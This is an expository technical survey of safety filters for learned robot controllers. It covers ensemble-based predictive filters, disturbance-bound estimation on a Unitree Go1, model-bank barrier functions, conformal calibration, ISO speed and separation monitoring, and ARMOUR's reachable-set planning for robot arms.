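Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, because the standard computation takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many samples. Model-based reinforcement learning often uses a probabilistic ensemble instead, which is a group of neural networks that each predict the next state and the size of the random noise. Where their predictions differ, there was probably too little training data.

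In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) built a filter called UPSi on such an ensemble. It searches for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the learned one, and encloses the possible states along that sequence in ellipsoids. Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits, and the last one must also lie in an invariant set.

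UPSi also requires the whole prediction to stay where the model is reliable. For each state and command, it divides the variance due to noise by the total variance, which includes the disagreement between the networks. If the noise variance is 0.04, the ratio is 0.8 when the disagreement adds 0.01 and 0.2 when it adds 0.16. The filter accepts only states and commands with a ratio above a chosen threshold. This prevents it from selecting a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

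Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the robot could reach. The theorem assumes that, wherever the ratio is high enough, the ensemble's average prediction has no error and its noise estimate is never too small. It also requires limits on how sharply the dynamics curve and how fast the noise changes. The first assumption is the weak point for a safety argument. Networks trained only on dry floors may agree closely about a wet floor and all be wrong, and the method would then treat states on the wet floor as reliable.

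On a simulated cart-pole, with the required constants known, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. To test the complete filter, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the ellipsoid calculation, dropped the controller that limits the ellipsoids' growth and relaxed some constraints. They acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantees. On a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone, with eight training runs each, this version had fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter on the same kind of model, and the robots learned their tasks about as well as without a filter. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone, which has 12 state variables, than on the pendulum. The optimisation is still too slow for real-time use.

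*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) avoids this optimisation by training the filter with reinforcement learning inside the ensemble model. The method, Dyna-SAuR, rewards the filter for every step in which the simulated robot is safe and the model is reliable, and penalises it heavily when either condition fails. Once the filter works in the model, it protects the real learning process. New data from that process make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less strict.

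In each state, the trained filter draws a boundary through the set of possible commands and changes a forbidden command to the nearest allowed one. The filter network describes the boundary with a vector u of length less than 1. Its direction shows which side is allowed, and its length shows how strict the filter is. For a single command between −1 and 1, u = 0.25 allows everything from −0.5 upwards, while u = −0.9 allows only commands from −1 to −0.8. In the experiments, a version that instead learned the boundary's usual coefficients never produced a reliable filter that also allowed good performance.

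Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart-pole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 commands. Over ten training runs on each, it had at most a hundredth as many failures as three other learning methods, and at most one failure per run on the cart-pole. These counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial dataset, which all the methods had in some form. On Walker, the region where the model is reliable grew less than on the cart-pole, and performance stopped improving.

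Dyna-SAuR does not prove that the real robot will stay safe. Eisele and colleagues say that safety carries over to the robot only as far as the model is accurate, and they check this accuracy by experiment. Because they allow unbounded noise, they aim for safety only over a limited time. The filter's expected reward gives a lower bound on the average time to failure, but only if the filter network estimates that reward correctly. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an expected reward at 90% of the maximum corresponds to an average of at least 298 steps before failure, or about six seconds at 50 Hz.

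## Legged and wheeled robots: estimating the bound during operation

The quadrotor's filter needed seconds or minutes to compute a new safety value whenever its disturbance band changed. A walking robot can step from carpet onto a wet floor and meet a new obstacle within the same second, so it cannot wait that long. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, did the slow computation before deployment by training a neural network to predict the safety value for many obstacle layouts and disturbance bounds. A separate module estimates the current bound while the robot moves. They tested the filter on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot.

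### A quadruped modelled as a car

Many quadruped controllers have two levels. A planner chooses a forward speed v and a turning rate w, and a locomotion policy moves the legs to follow them. Seen from the planner, the robot behaves roughly like a car with three state variables, its position (x, y) and its heading θ:

x' = v cos θ + d₁

y' = v sin θ + d₂

θ' = w + d₃

The disturbances d₁, d₂ and d₃ cover everything the car model leaves out, such as slipping feet, an extra load, or a locomotion policy that follows commands badly. The bound has two numbers, one for drift in position and one for drift in heading. Since a disturbance acts on every state variable, a wide enough bound can cover any error in the model.

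Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 training environments, each with one to ten round obstacles. They gave each environment its own disturbance bound, up to 1 m/s for position and 2 rad/s for heading, and computed the safety value on a grid. The network learned to reproduce these values from the robot's position and heading, the bound, and a scan from a LiDAR (a laser sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions). Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

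The network makes errors, so Lin and colleagues calibrated it with conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its errors on new data of the same kind. They compared the predicted and computed values at ten million points in environments not used in training. The network overestimated the safety value by more than 0.49 m at no more than 1% of these points. The filter therefore passes the planner's command only while the predicted value is above 0.49 m. Reducing that share to 0.1% would have required a margin of 0.99 m, which is large for a robot that has to walk through doorways.

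When the safety value is below the margin, the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that does not lower that value under the worst disturbance within the bound. If no such command exists, it returns one that comes close, so its output may not meet the safety condition.

The second module estimates the bound. It calculates where the car model without disturbances would have taken the robot over the past two seconds, then divides the distance between that point and the robot's actual position by two seconds. If the robot is 30 cm from the predicted point, the estimated drift is 0.15 m/s. The module collects these estimates over a further two seconds, discards the highest and lowest tenth, and sets the bound to the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations. The bound is a statistical summary of recent disturbances and is not guaranteed to enclose even those, because it may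 be smaller than some of the discarded estimates.

### Dry floors and an oily tarp

Lin and colleagues used the same filter with several controllers without retraining it. Steering commands came from a planner that avoided obstacles, a planner that headed straight for the goal, or a person. The locomotion controllers included Walk-These-Ways, which was trained by reinforcement learning, and a model-based controller from Unitree. The team also filtered ABS-Agile, a learned policy that handles both planning and locomotion and comes from an earlier system, Agile But Safe (ABS).

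In simulation, the robot crossed a field with four obstacles while its load and the floor's friction varied. The table gives the number of collisions in 100 trials.

| Controller | No filter | Filter without bound estimate | Filter without calibration | Complete filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-Agile | 25 | 35 | 19 | 9 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, Walk-These-Ways | 28 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Straight-to-goal planner, Walk-These-Ways | 80 | 79 | 55 | 8 |

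Without the bound estimate, the filter barely helped. ABS-Agile even had more collisions with it, though a difference of that size could be chance. With ABS's own safety filter, which also lacks the estimate, 20 collisions still occurred. The complete filter reduced ABS-Agile's average speed in successful runs from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s.

Lin and colleagues ran five combinations of controllers through a maze on the physical robot, ten times each. The robot collided in 31 of 50 runs without the filter and in one with it. When they laid an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle, the robot collided in 48 of 50 runs without the filter and in nine with it. They tested the ABS filter only with the ABS-Agile policy. On the tarp, that pairing had eight collisions in ten runs, compared with one for the new filter and the same policy.

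This is stronger hardware evidence than the drone flights provided, because the floor fell outside the planner's assumptions and there were enough trials to give a realistic failure rate. The robot was far safer than before, but it still hit something in nearly a fifth of its runs on the slippery floor, so its limit can't be called guaranteed.

Lin and colleagues had to make two changes for narrow corridors. They discarded all LiDAR readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, which was probably necessary because the training environments had no walls. They also switched off the calibration margin, which removed the allowance for network errors where the robot had the least room.

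### Two seconds late

Lin and colleagues say that one cause of the remaining collisions is an unavoidable delay, because the estimate reflects a change in the floor only after the robot has moved on it for some time. The length of this delay can be calculated from the published settings. Suppose the robot has been walking without drift, steps onto ice, and then drifts sideways at a steady 0.6 m/s.

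| Time on the ice | Estimated bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0.41 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.58 m/s |

The bound is false for about 2.1 seconds, during which a robot walking at 1 m/s covers about two metres. After half a second, the bound is a twelfth of the true drift, because most of the data still come from the dry floor and the module has discarded its highest estimates.

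The module also loses all its data from the ice about four seconds after the robot leaves it, so those data do not help on the next patch. An engineer could set a minimum for the bound, but the robot would then move more slowly on good floors.

A shorter window would let the robot react sooner but would make the drift estimate more sensitive to noise. If each position measurement can be off by 2 cm, the estimate can be off by 0.02 m/s over two seconds, but by 0.4 m/s over a tenth of a second. With an error that large, the robot would mistake normal ground for ice and keep away from it.

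A short window is useful when a drone drops its load. A drone carrying a load equal to 30% of its own mass needs 30% more thrust to hover. If the load falls off and the thrust stays the same, the drone accelerates upwards at 2.9 m/s², rising 1.5 cm in a tenth of a second but nearly six metres in two seconds.

### Thousands of candidate models

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the window by testing a stored bank of candidate models instead of estimating a bound from scratch. Each model has its own values for conditions such as wind, drag and load. After every time step, each candidate predicts the latest state from the previous one, and the safety filter sums that candidate's squared errors over a short look-back window. The filter keeps every candidate whose total is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest and requires the command to satisfy the barrier condition for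 all of them.

MIMIC also followed several models, but it discarded refuted ones, and SQUID's intervals could only shrink. This method can return to an old candidate because readings from before a change drop out of the window. In the main simulation, the window covered five steps, or 0.1 s. Suppose the wind force switches from +0.07 to −0.07 newtons. After two steps, three of the five readings still come from the old wind, and the best-fitting candidate has a force of about +0.014 newtons. After five steps, all the readings come from the new wind, and the fit is correct.

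A generous tolerance can also make the filter account for conditions the robot has not tested. A car driven gently moves almost the same way on dry and wet floors, so low-friction candidates fit the recent data about as well as high-friction ones. A generous tolerance keeps both, and the filter must then choose commands that are safe for either. With zero tolerance, the filter keeps only the best fit, and noise may determine which friction that is.

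AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if four conditions hold at every step:

- The bank contains a candidate at least as pessimistic as the truth about the barrier condition.
- The tolerance is large enough to keep that candidate.
- Some command satisfies the condition for every candidate kept.
- A change of dynamics does not by itself break the intermediate conditions from which the barrier is built.

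The second condition is hard to check because the tolerance it requires depends on the unknown dynamics. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the tolerance by trial and error. The only tolerance certain to satisfy the condition keeps the whole bank, which turns the method into an ordinary worst-case filter.

In the simulation, a drone with an unknown 30% load descended through five gates while the wind reversed three times. With a bank of 11,341 models, it reached the goal safely from all 26 starting points. With three filters that adapt continuously, it did so from between 62% and 88% of the starting points, depending on the filter. A filter with fixed worst-case bounds was always safe, but only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and did not return. Raising the tolerance from zero to the highest tested value increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7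 to 26.7 cm.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, the new method's bank included the load as an unknown, whereas the three adaptive filters modelled only an unknown force. Second, whenever a filter found no valid command, the program applied the unfiltered one. Every collision under the adaptive filters came after this happened, so a better fallback might have prevented some of them.

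AL-Sunni and colleagues then flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, with 250,000 candidates and a window of three steps. The drone stayed clear of an obstacle in all eight flights while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. With a filter that used a fixed model, it violated the limit in six of eight. The drone also coped with a swinging load, and with someone cutting the load's rope in flight. On a one-tenth-scale racing car with slippery plastic tyres, a controller that used the best-fitting model completed six laps, while one with a fixed model crashed.

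All the hardware tests used a tolerance of zero, so the robots relied on a single model at any moment and had no enclosure. The tests show that the program can find a good model fast enough to be useful, but not how often the best fit is too optimistic, which is the problem the tolerance is meant to guard against.

### A margin around the obstacles

Engineers can also leave disturbances out of the model and treat every obstacle as larger than it is. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) tested a filter built this way on a wheeled delivery robot that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 2 m.

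Derajić's network predicts only part of the safety value. The program computes the distance to the nearest visible obstacle directly, then subtracts a correction predicted by the network. Suppose the robot is heading straight for a long wall 1.5 m away and needs 2 m to turn parallel to it. The correction should be 2 m, which gives a safety value of −0.5 m. If the network outputs 1.4 m instead, the safety value is 0.1 m, and the program wrongly classifies the state as safe. The correction is never negative, though, so no network error can make the program classify a position inside a visible obstacle as safe.

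The filter also depends on detecting obstacles early enough. The local map reaches 3 m in each direction, and the robot moves 5 cm between updates, so a new obstacle first appears at least 2.95 m away. That leaves almost a metre to spare in front of a flat wall. In an inner corner between two shelves, the robot may need more than 2.95 m to turn.

In simulation, Derajić compared a drone version of the learned filter with a barrier built by hand from the distance to the obstacles. The learned filter succeeded in 91.5% of 200 runs and the hand-built barrier in 58.5%. With obstacle sizes absent from training, the rates were 90.5% and 45%.

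With the filter, the physical delivery robot got through all ten obstacle layouts, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. In one recorded run, the barrier value briefly dropped below zero, perhaps because of measurement noise or an error in the model. The robot did not touch anything, because the enlarged outlines left a physical gap and the filter soon restored a positive value.

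If the outlines were 10 cm too large, for example, a value of −3 cm would mean the robot could still keep 7 cm away from the real obstacle. Derajić notes that no guarantee applies while the value is negative, because the robot is then outside the set the barrier is supposed to keep it in. The margin thus serves as a disturbance bound. To rely on it, an engineer would have to know how far the combined errors can push the robot, and ten successful layouts are not enough to establish that. A robot that failed in a quarter of all layouts would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

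The grid computation behind these networks took 16 hours with only four state variables, which limits it to simple robot models. For larger models, Derajić replaces the grid with a search over sequences of commands. In many robots, the command enters the dynamics linearly and has straight-sided limits, so the command that raises the safety value fastest is always at a corner of those limits. The search therefore tries only corner commands. It starts from a given state, records the smallest safety margin along each sequence, and keeps the sequence for which that margin is largest. Two motors give four corners, so there are about a million possible ten-step sequences, and the search usually explores only the most promising.

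Networks trained on these results handled models with up to 13 state variables. However, an incomplete search makes a state look less safe than it is, and a search that stops too early can miss a later collision and make the state look safer than it is. This version includes no disturbances.

### Learning the filter without a bound

Each of these filters starts from equations of motion. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, learn the filter from experience without these equations. The engineer supplies only the motor limits and a measured signal that becomes negative when the robot fails, such as its height minus the minimum allowed.

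The barrier condition can be checked without the robot's equations of motion, because it depends only on the safety value and the rate at which that value changes under each command. One network learns the safety value, and another learns the rate as a linear function of the command. The filter then applies the usual barrier condition to these learned quantities. For example, if a command lowers the safety value from 0.50 to 0.47 in 0.05 s, the rate is −0.6 per second. With α(V) = V, the rate may not be below −0.5, so the command fails the condition.

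This approach avoids the hardest problem with enclosures, which is obtaining the bound. It also accounts for effects that an engineer might forget to model, since they are present in the data. On a simple simulated system with a known solution, the learned value closely matched that solution, even at its sharp edges. In harder simulated tasks, the filter greatly reduced failures during training, and the robots learned faster than with the other methods Kim and Kim tested.

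However, the convergence result assumes that the dynamics are fixed, that the command enters them linearly, and that the safety value is differentiable. The proof covers each network's update separately, with the other network's output held fixed, whereas in practice both change together. It also assumes exact updates at every state and command, while a real program has a finite network and only the data it has collected.

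Kim and Kim add a discount to stabilize early learning and reduce it as training goes on, because only the undiscounted value describes lasting safety. In theory, halving the error takes seven rounds of updates at the initial setting, where each round shrinks it by about 10%, and almost 7,000 rounds at the final setting.

The result contains no disturbance bound that the filter could widen when the floor becomes slippery. Its training also averages over outcomes. If the same command sometimes works and sometimes makes the robot slide, the network learns a rate in between, whereas a worst-case filter would assume the robot slides. The robot also has to fail during training to learn what failure is. These failures do no damage in a simulator, but Kim and Kim have not tested the method on a physical robot.

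### Correcting a learned value on the move

A learned safety value can be wrong in situations that were rare in training. Lin and colleagues' calibration holds only for environments like those in their validation data, and they suggest calibrating during operation instead. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a method called ACoFi.

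Their filter predicts the safety value after the proposed command. One step later, it computes a corrected value from the new camera image and records how much too high the prediction was. It uses these overestimates to set a margin. Suppose the last ten, sorted by size, were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the filter is allowed to be wrong 20% of the time. The margin is then the ninth value, 0.3. The proposed command passes only if its predicted value exceeds 0.3 plus a small extra amount. Otherwise, a learned backup policy takes over.

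Ordinary conformal prediction requires the order of the data to be irrelevant, which is not true of a moving robot. The adaptive version adjusts its own error allowance after every step:

new allowance = old allowance + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the overestimate was larger than the margin, and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the allowance by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises the allowance by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four steps without one, so in the long run no more than about 20% of steps can be misses. This holds even if the robot's surroundings change, and it needs no Lipschitz constant, kernel or noise limit.

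But it guarantees little about any particular moment. If the allowance starts at 0.2, the published formula permits up to 37 misses in the first 100 steps and 217 in the first 1,000, and they can all occur together. After 80 steps without an overestimate, the allowance has risen to 1 and the filter adds no margin. It would then take 25 misses in a row to bring the allowance back to zero, where the filter switches to the backup regardless of the network's prediction. A robot that starts close to a wall can reach it in far fewer than 25 steps.

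The rate also covers all steps, including those under the backup policy. If the backup controls 600 of 1,000 steps, 200 misses could make up half of the main controller's 400 steps. Huriot and colleagues state that at least 80% of the main controller's steps would meet the limit, but this does not follow from their theorem.

A more basic limit is that the filter compares the network's prediction with a corrected figure that also comes from the learned value, so a network that consistently overestimates safety on a wet floor produces few misses. Huriot and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as soft rather than hard, and they do not claim that the backup policy is safe.

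In a simulated driving task with camera images, the learned value fell below zero in 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 36 with ACoFi at a target of 20%. These counts rely on the same learned value, so they are not counts of collisions. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run from about six to little more than one.

### Feet, impacts and jumps

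Almost every method so far assumes that a small change in the state makes a small change in the motion. A foot hitting the floor breaks this assumption. If a foot comes down at 1 m/s and a hard floor stops it in a millisecond, it decelerates at 1,000 m/s². One millimetre higher, it was in free fall, accelerating at about 10 m/s². A Lipschitz constant that covers both states has to be about a million per second squared. With that constant, a sample one centimetre away limits the acceleration only to within 10,000 m/s², which is too loose for a filter to use. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel does no better, because a function with a jump has no finite norm in the kernel's space.

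The barrier condition also fails at impacts, because it limits how fast h may fall and an impact can change h instantly. Suppose a hopping robot uses the cart's barrier, h = s − v²/4, and is 0.3 m from its stopping limit, moving forwards at 1 m/s. Its h is 0.05, so the robot is safe. If the landing turns some of its downward speed into forward speed and v jumps to 1.4 m/s, h drops to −0.19 before the filter can respond. The filter would have to check before the landing that every possible impact leaves the robot in the safe set. For that, the engineer needs an enclosure of the impact, including how much the foot bounces or slips. AL-Sunni and colleagues' fourth condition is of this kind.

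The moment of impact is uncertain too. If the height of the floor is known to within a centimetre, the foot can land up to 10 ms earlier or later than predicted. During that window, the predicted set has to include both states where the foot is still falling and states where it has landed, much as Rinner and Kuipers's prediction had to cover two inflows to their tank.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the feet out of the model. Walk-These-Ways takes three strides a second, so each two-second drift estimate averages over six strides, which smooths out the individual impacts. This averaging is why a car model can describe a quadruped, but it also means that a foot sliding at 1 m/s for 0.2 s adds only 0.1 m/s to the estimate. The filter does not protect the robot from falling over, because its safety limits cover only the robot's position and heading. Balance depends on the locomotion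 policy, which the filter does not check.

Kim and Kim included contact in a simulation of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to keep its body above a minimum height and nearly upright. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover contact, but the filter still reduced failures during training. They suggest that learning from states sampled at fixed intervals smooths over the abrupt changes caused by contact. In a million filtering steps after training, the learned condition had no solution in 0.23% of cases, compared with none on the three systems without contact. This percentage measures how often the networks rated no command as safe, not how often the robot fell after a command rated safe.

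## Robot arms near people: worst-case limits in industrial practice

Engineers who install robot arms in factories usually fix a worst-case bound beforehand rather than estimate one while the robot runs. For arms that share a space with people, one established method is speed and separation monitoring. A sensor, often a laser scanner, measures the distance between the arm and the nearest person, and the arm stops if that distance falls below a protective limit.

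The system assumes only that the person may walk straight towards the arm, starting immediately, at a fixed top speed. It does not predict what the person will do. The assumption gives an enclosure, since after t seconds the person must be within a circle whose radius is the top speed times t. The calculation represents the arm's dynamics as a stopping distance, which manufacturers measure at several speeds and loads, so it does not require the arm's equations of motion.

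### The protective distance

The formula comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 technical specification by the International Organization for Standardization that is better known as ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table is for an arm that takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at a constant rate. Braking takes 0.3 s from 1 m/s and 0.15 s from 0.5 m/s. The person's assumed speed is 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safety equipment.

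| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| S_r | distance the arm moves before it starts braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| S_s | distance the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C | how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
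| Z_r | error in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S_p | protective distance | 1.85 m | 1.45 m |

The value of C applies to a scanner at waist height, which detects a person's body but can miss an outstretched arm. ISO 13855 sets the allowance for an arm's reach at 0.85 m. Here that allowance is larger than the robot's entire contribution to the distance, so a better sensor would shorten the distance more than better brakes would.

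A learned controller may speed the arm up during the 0.1 s before braking starts, and the 2016 specification requires designers to allow for this. If the arm can accelerate at 5 m/s², it could be moving at 1.5 m/s when it begins to brake, which increases the protective distance from 1.85 to 2.30 m. A separate monitor that limits the arm to 1 m/s avoids the extra 45 cm and requires no information about the controller.

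The walking speed is a convention, and people can run. If someone runs at 3 m/s with an arm stretched out, and the measurement errors are as large as the formula allows, their hand reaches the robot while the robot is still moving at 0.57 m/s. If their arms were at their sides, the 0.85 m allowed for reach would more than cover the extra distance. The limit therefore often holds even when its main assumption, the walking speed, is wrong, but only because the allowance for reach is larger than needed in those cases.

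### From specification to standard

ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. A full international standard has more standing than a technical specification. Speed and separation monitoring now has its own clause, and Annex L covers the separation distance. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to comply with it, and designers should take their terms and values from it. The limits on how hard an arm may press or strike a person are in an informative annex, which gives guidance only.

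The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a complete application as collaborative, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. For example, attaching a knife to an arm changes the hazard it poses.

The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover consumer products or service robots, such as a robot that folds laundry in someone's home. It also does not cover hazards from a platform's motion when an arm is mounted on a moving platform.

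Measured stopping distances are valid for the loads used in the tests, and the installer normally specifies what the arm will carry. If a learned controller picks up whatever objects it finds, the load may be unknown, since a bottle could be empty or full, and the measured distances may not apply.

### Bounding the arm's own motion

*Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) presents ARMOUR, a system that plans and controls the motion of an arm whose shape is known but whose masses, centres of mass and inertias are known only to within intervals. In the simulations, each link's mass could differ from its nominal value by up to 3%, and its inertia varied accordingly.

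The controller first computes the torques that would produce the planned motion if the nominal masses were correct. It then uses interval arithmetic to find the largest torque error that could result from errors in those masses, and adds a correction. For a 1 kg link whose centre of mass is 0.5 m from the joint, holding the link horizontal against gravity takes 4.9 newton-metres, so a 3% error in mass changes the required torque by about 0.15 newton-metres.

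The correction keeps the tracking error below a fixed limit. Let e be the difference between the planned and actual joint angles, and let r = e' + 5e, where e' is the rate of change of e. Michaux and colleagues define an energy-like quantity V = ½ rᵀMr, where M is the arm's inertia matrix, and the controller keeps V below 0.01. In effect, 0.01 − V is a control barrier function. The smallest eigenvalue of M, the arm's least inertia in any direction, was 5.10. The magnitude of r is therefore at most √(2 × 0.01/5.10) = 0.063, and no joint can be more than 0.063/5 = 0.0125 rad, or 0.7°, from its planned angle. If a 0.9 m arm is stretched out, that error in the shoulder alone moves the hand by 1.1 cm.

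This limit does not grow with time, so ARMOUR avoids the spreading that affected the platoon's boxes. However, a tighter limit or a heavier unknown load requires stronger corrections, which take more torque. Michaux and colleagues compared their correction with an earlier interval-based one, using errors of 0 to 30% in mass and inertia and 100 trials at each level. For the same error limit, their correction needed less torque, and the torque rose much less as the uncertainty increased.

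Michaux and colleagues found the smallest eigenvalue by sampling a million arm positions, which is only about seven values per joint if they are evenly spread. Like a Lipschitz constant estimated from data, a sampled minimum can err only on the unsafe side, though an eigenvalue 10% lower would raise the error limit by just 5%. The paper's printed limit on the velocity error is 0.025 rad/s, but its formula gives 0.125. The collision check doesn't use this limit, but the checks on joint speed and motor torque do, so using the printed value would make both too lenient.

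### Checking many plans at once

ARMOUR chooses from a continuous family of plans, each described by one number k between −1 and 1 for each joint. It encloses the arm's motion in polynomial zonotopes, which are sets whose points are polynomials in variables that each range from −1 to 1. This form preserves how the motion depends on the chosen plan.

Suppose that during some short period a joint's angle in degrees is

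10 + 3k + 0.5x + 0.7y

where x stands for the moment within the period and y for the tracking error. Over all plans, the angle lies between 5.8 and 14.2. Setting k = −1 narrows it to between 5.8 and 8.2. If an obstacle begins at 9°, the plan is safe when 10 + 3k + 1.2 ≤ 9, which means k ≤ −0.73. An ordinary interval from 5.8 to 14.2 would have shown only that some plan might hit the obstacle. The formula also covers every moment in the period, so no collision can slip between two checks.

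For a real arm, the program carries such sets through the geometry from shoulder to hand to calculate the space each link could occupy. It does a similar calculation for the torques to check that the motors can deliver the corrections. An optimiser then looks for values of k that satisfy all these limits and bring the arm closest to the next waypoint.

Every plan lasts one second and ends with the arm at rest. The arm follows the first half of a plan while the computer searches for the next one. If the search fails, the arm finishes the old plan, as Selim and colleagues' robots did. The method's predecessor, ARMTD (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020, *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*), already had this fallback but did not allow for uncertain masses.

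The waypoints can come from any source, including a learned model, because the checks apply even if a waypoint lies inside an obstacle. Michaux and colleagues used conventional planners.

### Results for ARMOUR

The main simulation placed a seven-joint Kinova arm among 13 to 40 boxes in 100 random scenes. ARMTD and CHOMP, a widely used trajectory optimiser, received the true masses, while ARMOUR received only the intervals.

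| Method | Reached the goal | Crashed | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOUR | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| ARMTD | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| CHOMP | 87 | 13 | 0 |

In seven harder scenes, such as reaching through a small window, CHOMP crashed every time. ARMOUR completed six of them when a second planner supplied a rough path and none when its waypoints followed a straight line, but it never crashed. Its planning steps took 365 ms on average, within the half-second available, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

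However, the arm moves slowly. With the published settings, each joint ends a plan within 3.75° of where it started. The arm replans every half-second, so a joint averages at most about 5° a second and takes at least about 18 seconds to make a quarter turn.

Michaux and colleagues demonstrated the system on a physical Kinova arm holding a two-pound dumbbell, whose mass could vary by 3%, or 27 g. By comparison, the mass of a half-litre bottle could vary by 500 g if its fill is unknown. They don't report how many trials they ran. The model leaves out friction, which is considerable in geared joints, although they say it could be added. Their proof assumes that the torque changes continuously, whereas the real controller holds each command for a millisecond. The demonstration shows that the computation works in real time, but gives little evidence that the intervals enclose a real arm's behaviour.

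ARMOUR's tests did not include people. All the obstacles stood still, and the program had their positions. A search does not account for someone who walks in just after it starts, so the arm could take up to 1.5 s to stop. At 1.6 m/s, the person covers 2.4 m in that time, compared with 0.64 m in the earlier example. Near people, ARMOUR would need a faster monitor running alongside it.

An arm can also endanger what it carries. *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to objects that rest unfastened on the robot, like a glass on a waiter's tray. The team's program computes bounds on the forces and torques at the contact, allowing for an uncertain friction coefficient, and they tested it in simulation and on a real arm. If the coefficient could be as low as 0.3, for instance, a level tray must not accelerate or brake at more than 2.9 m/s², so stopping from 1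 m/s takes at least 17 cm. A hard emergency stop to protect a person in front of the arm would throw the glass.

### Shields for learned arm policies

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) combined a check on human motion with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their shield lets the policy choose any action, then checks the action repeatedly while the arm carries it out. If the action becomes unsafe, a failsafe planner replaces it with a motion that stops the arm before a collision could occur.

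Checking during the action matters because people move quickly. If the shield checked a 0.2 s action only at the start, someone who began walking 0.05 s later could cover 24 cm before the next check. Thumm and Althoff describe their method as the first to give provable safety for reinforcement learning with continuous actions, many state variables and hard-to-predict surroundings. They developed it in a simulation of an arm on a desk with a person working beside it. The guarantee concerns the arm's motion, so a person can still walk into a stopped arm.

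*X-Safe* (2026) used action masking on arm policies to try to make one safeguard work on different arms. Masking removes unsafe actions from the policy's choices instead of replacing an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. Both methods need a valid prediction of how far the arm will travel before it stops.

### Testing a bound against recorded motion

Engineers can check such a prediction with a reachset conformance test. They record the arm's motion under known commands, compute the model's reachable set for the same starting states and commands, and check whether every measurement lies inside the set. If a measurement lies outside, they widen the model's bounds just enough to include it.

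Suppose a joint's acceleration equals the command plus an unknown error of at most W. A command of 2 rad/s², held for half a second from rest, should turn the joint by 0.25 rad, give or take 0.125W. Three recordings give 0.254, 0.262 and 0.243 rad. The second is furthest from the prediction, by 0.012 rad, so W must be at least 0.096 rad/s². An engineer who had assumed a W of 0.05 rad/s² would have to almost double it. A real test also has to allow for sensor error.

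Conformance testing uses data to widen an enclosure, rather than to narrow one as SQUID did, so the result depends heavily on which motions the engineers record. If future motions statistically resemble the recorded ones, the chance that the next motion needs a larger W than any of the n earlier ones is at most 1 in n + 1, or 1% after 99 recordings. The test provides no such bound for a load or speed missing from the recordings.

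### When cutting the power is unsafe

All these methods end with the arm at rest. If the computer fails, a typical industrial arm can lose power safely and stay at rest without sensors or software, because springs close its brakes when the current stops and its base is fixed to the floor. The stopped arm might still pin someone against a table, which is one reason ISO 10218-2 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power.

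A standing humanoid that has to balance has no safe state with its power off. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and its motors lose power, a slight lean grows about tenfold in 0.7 s. If a robot 1.7 m tall fell like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and it could hit anyone within 1.7 m.

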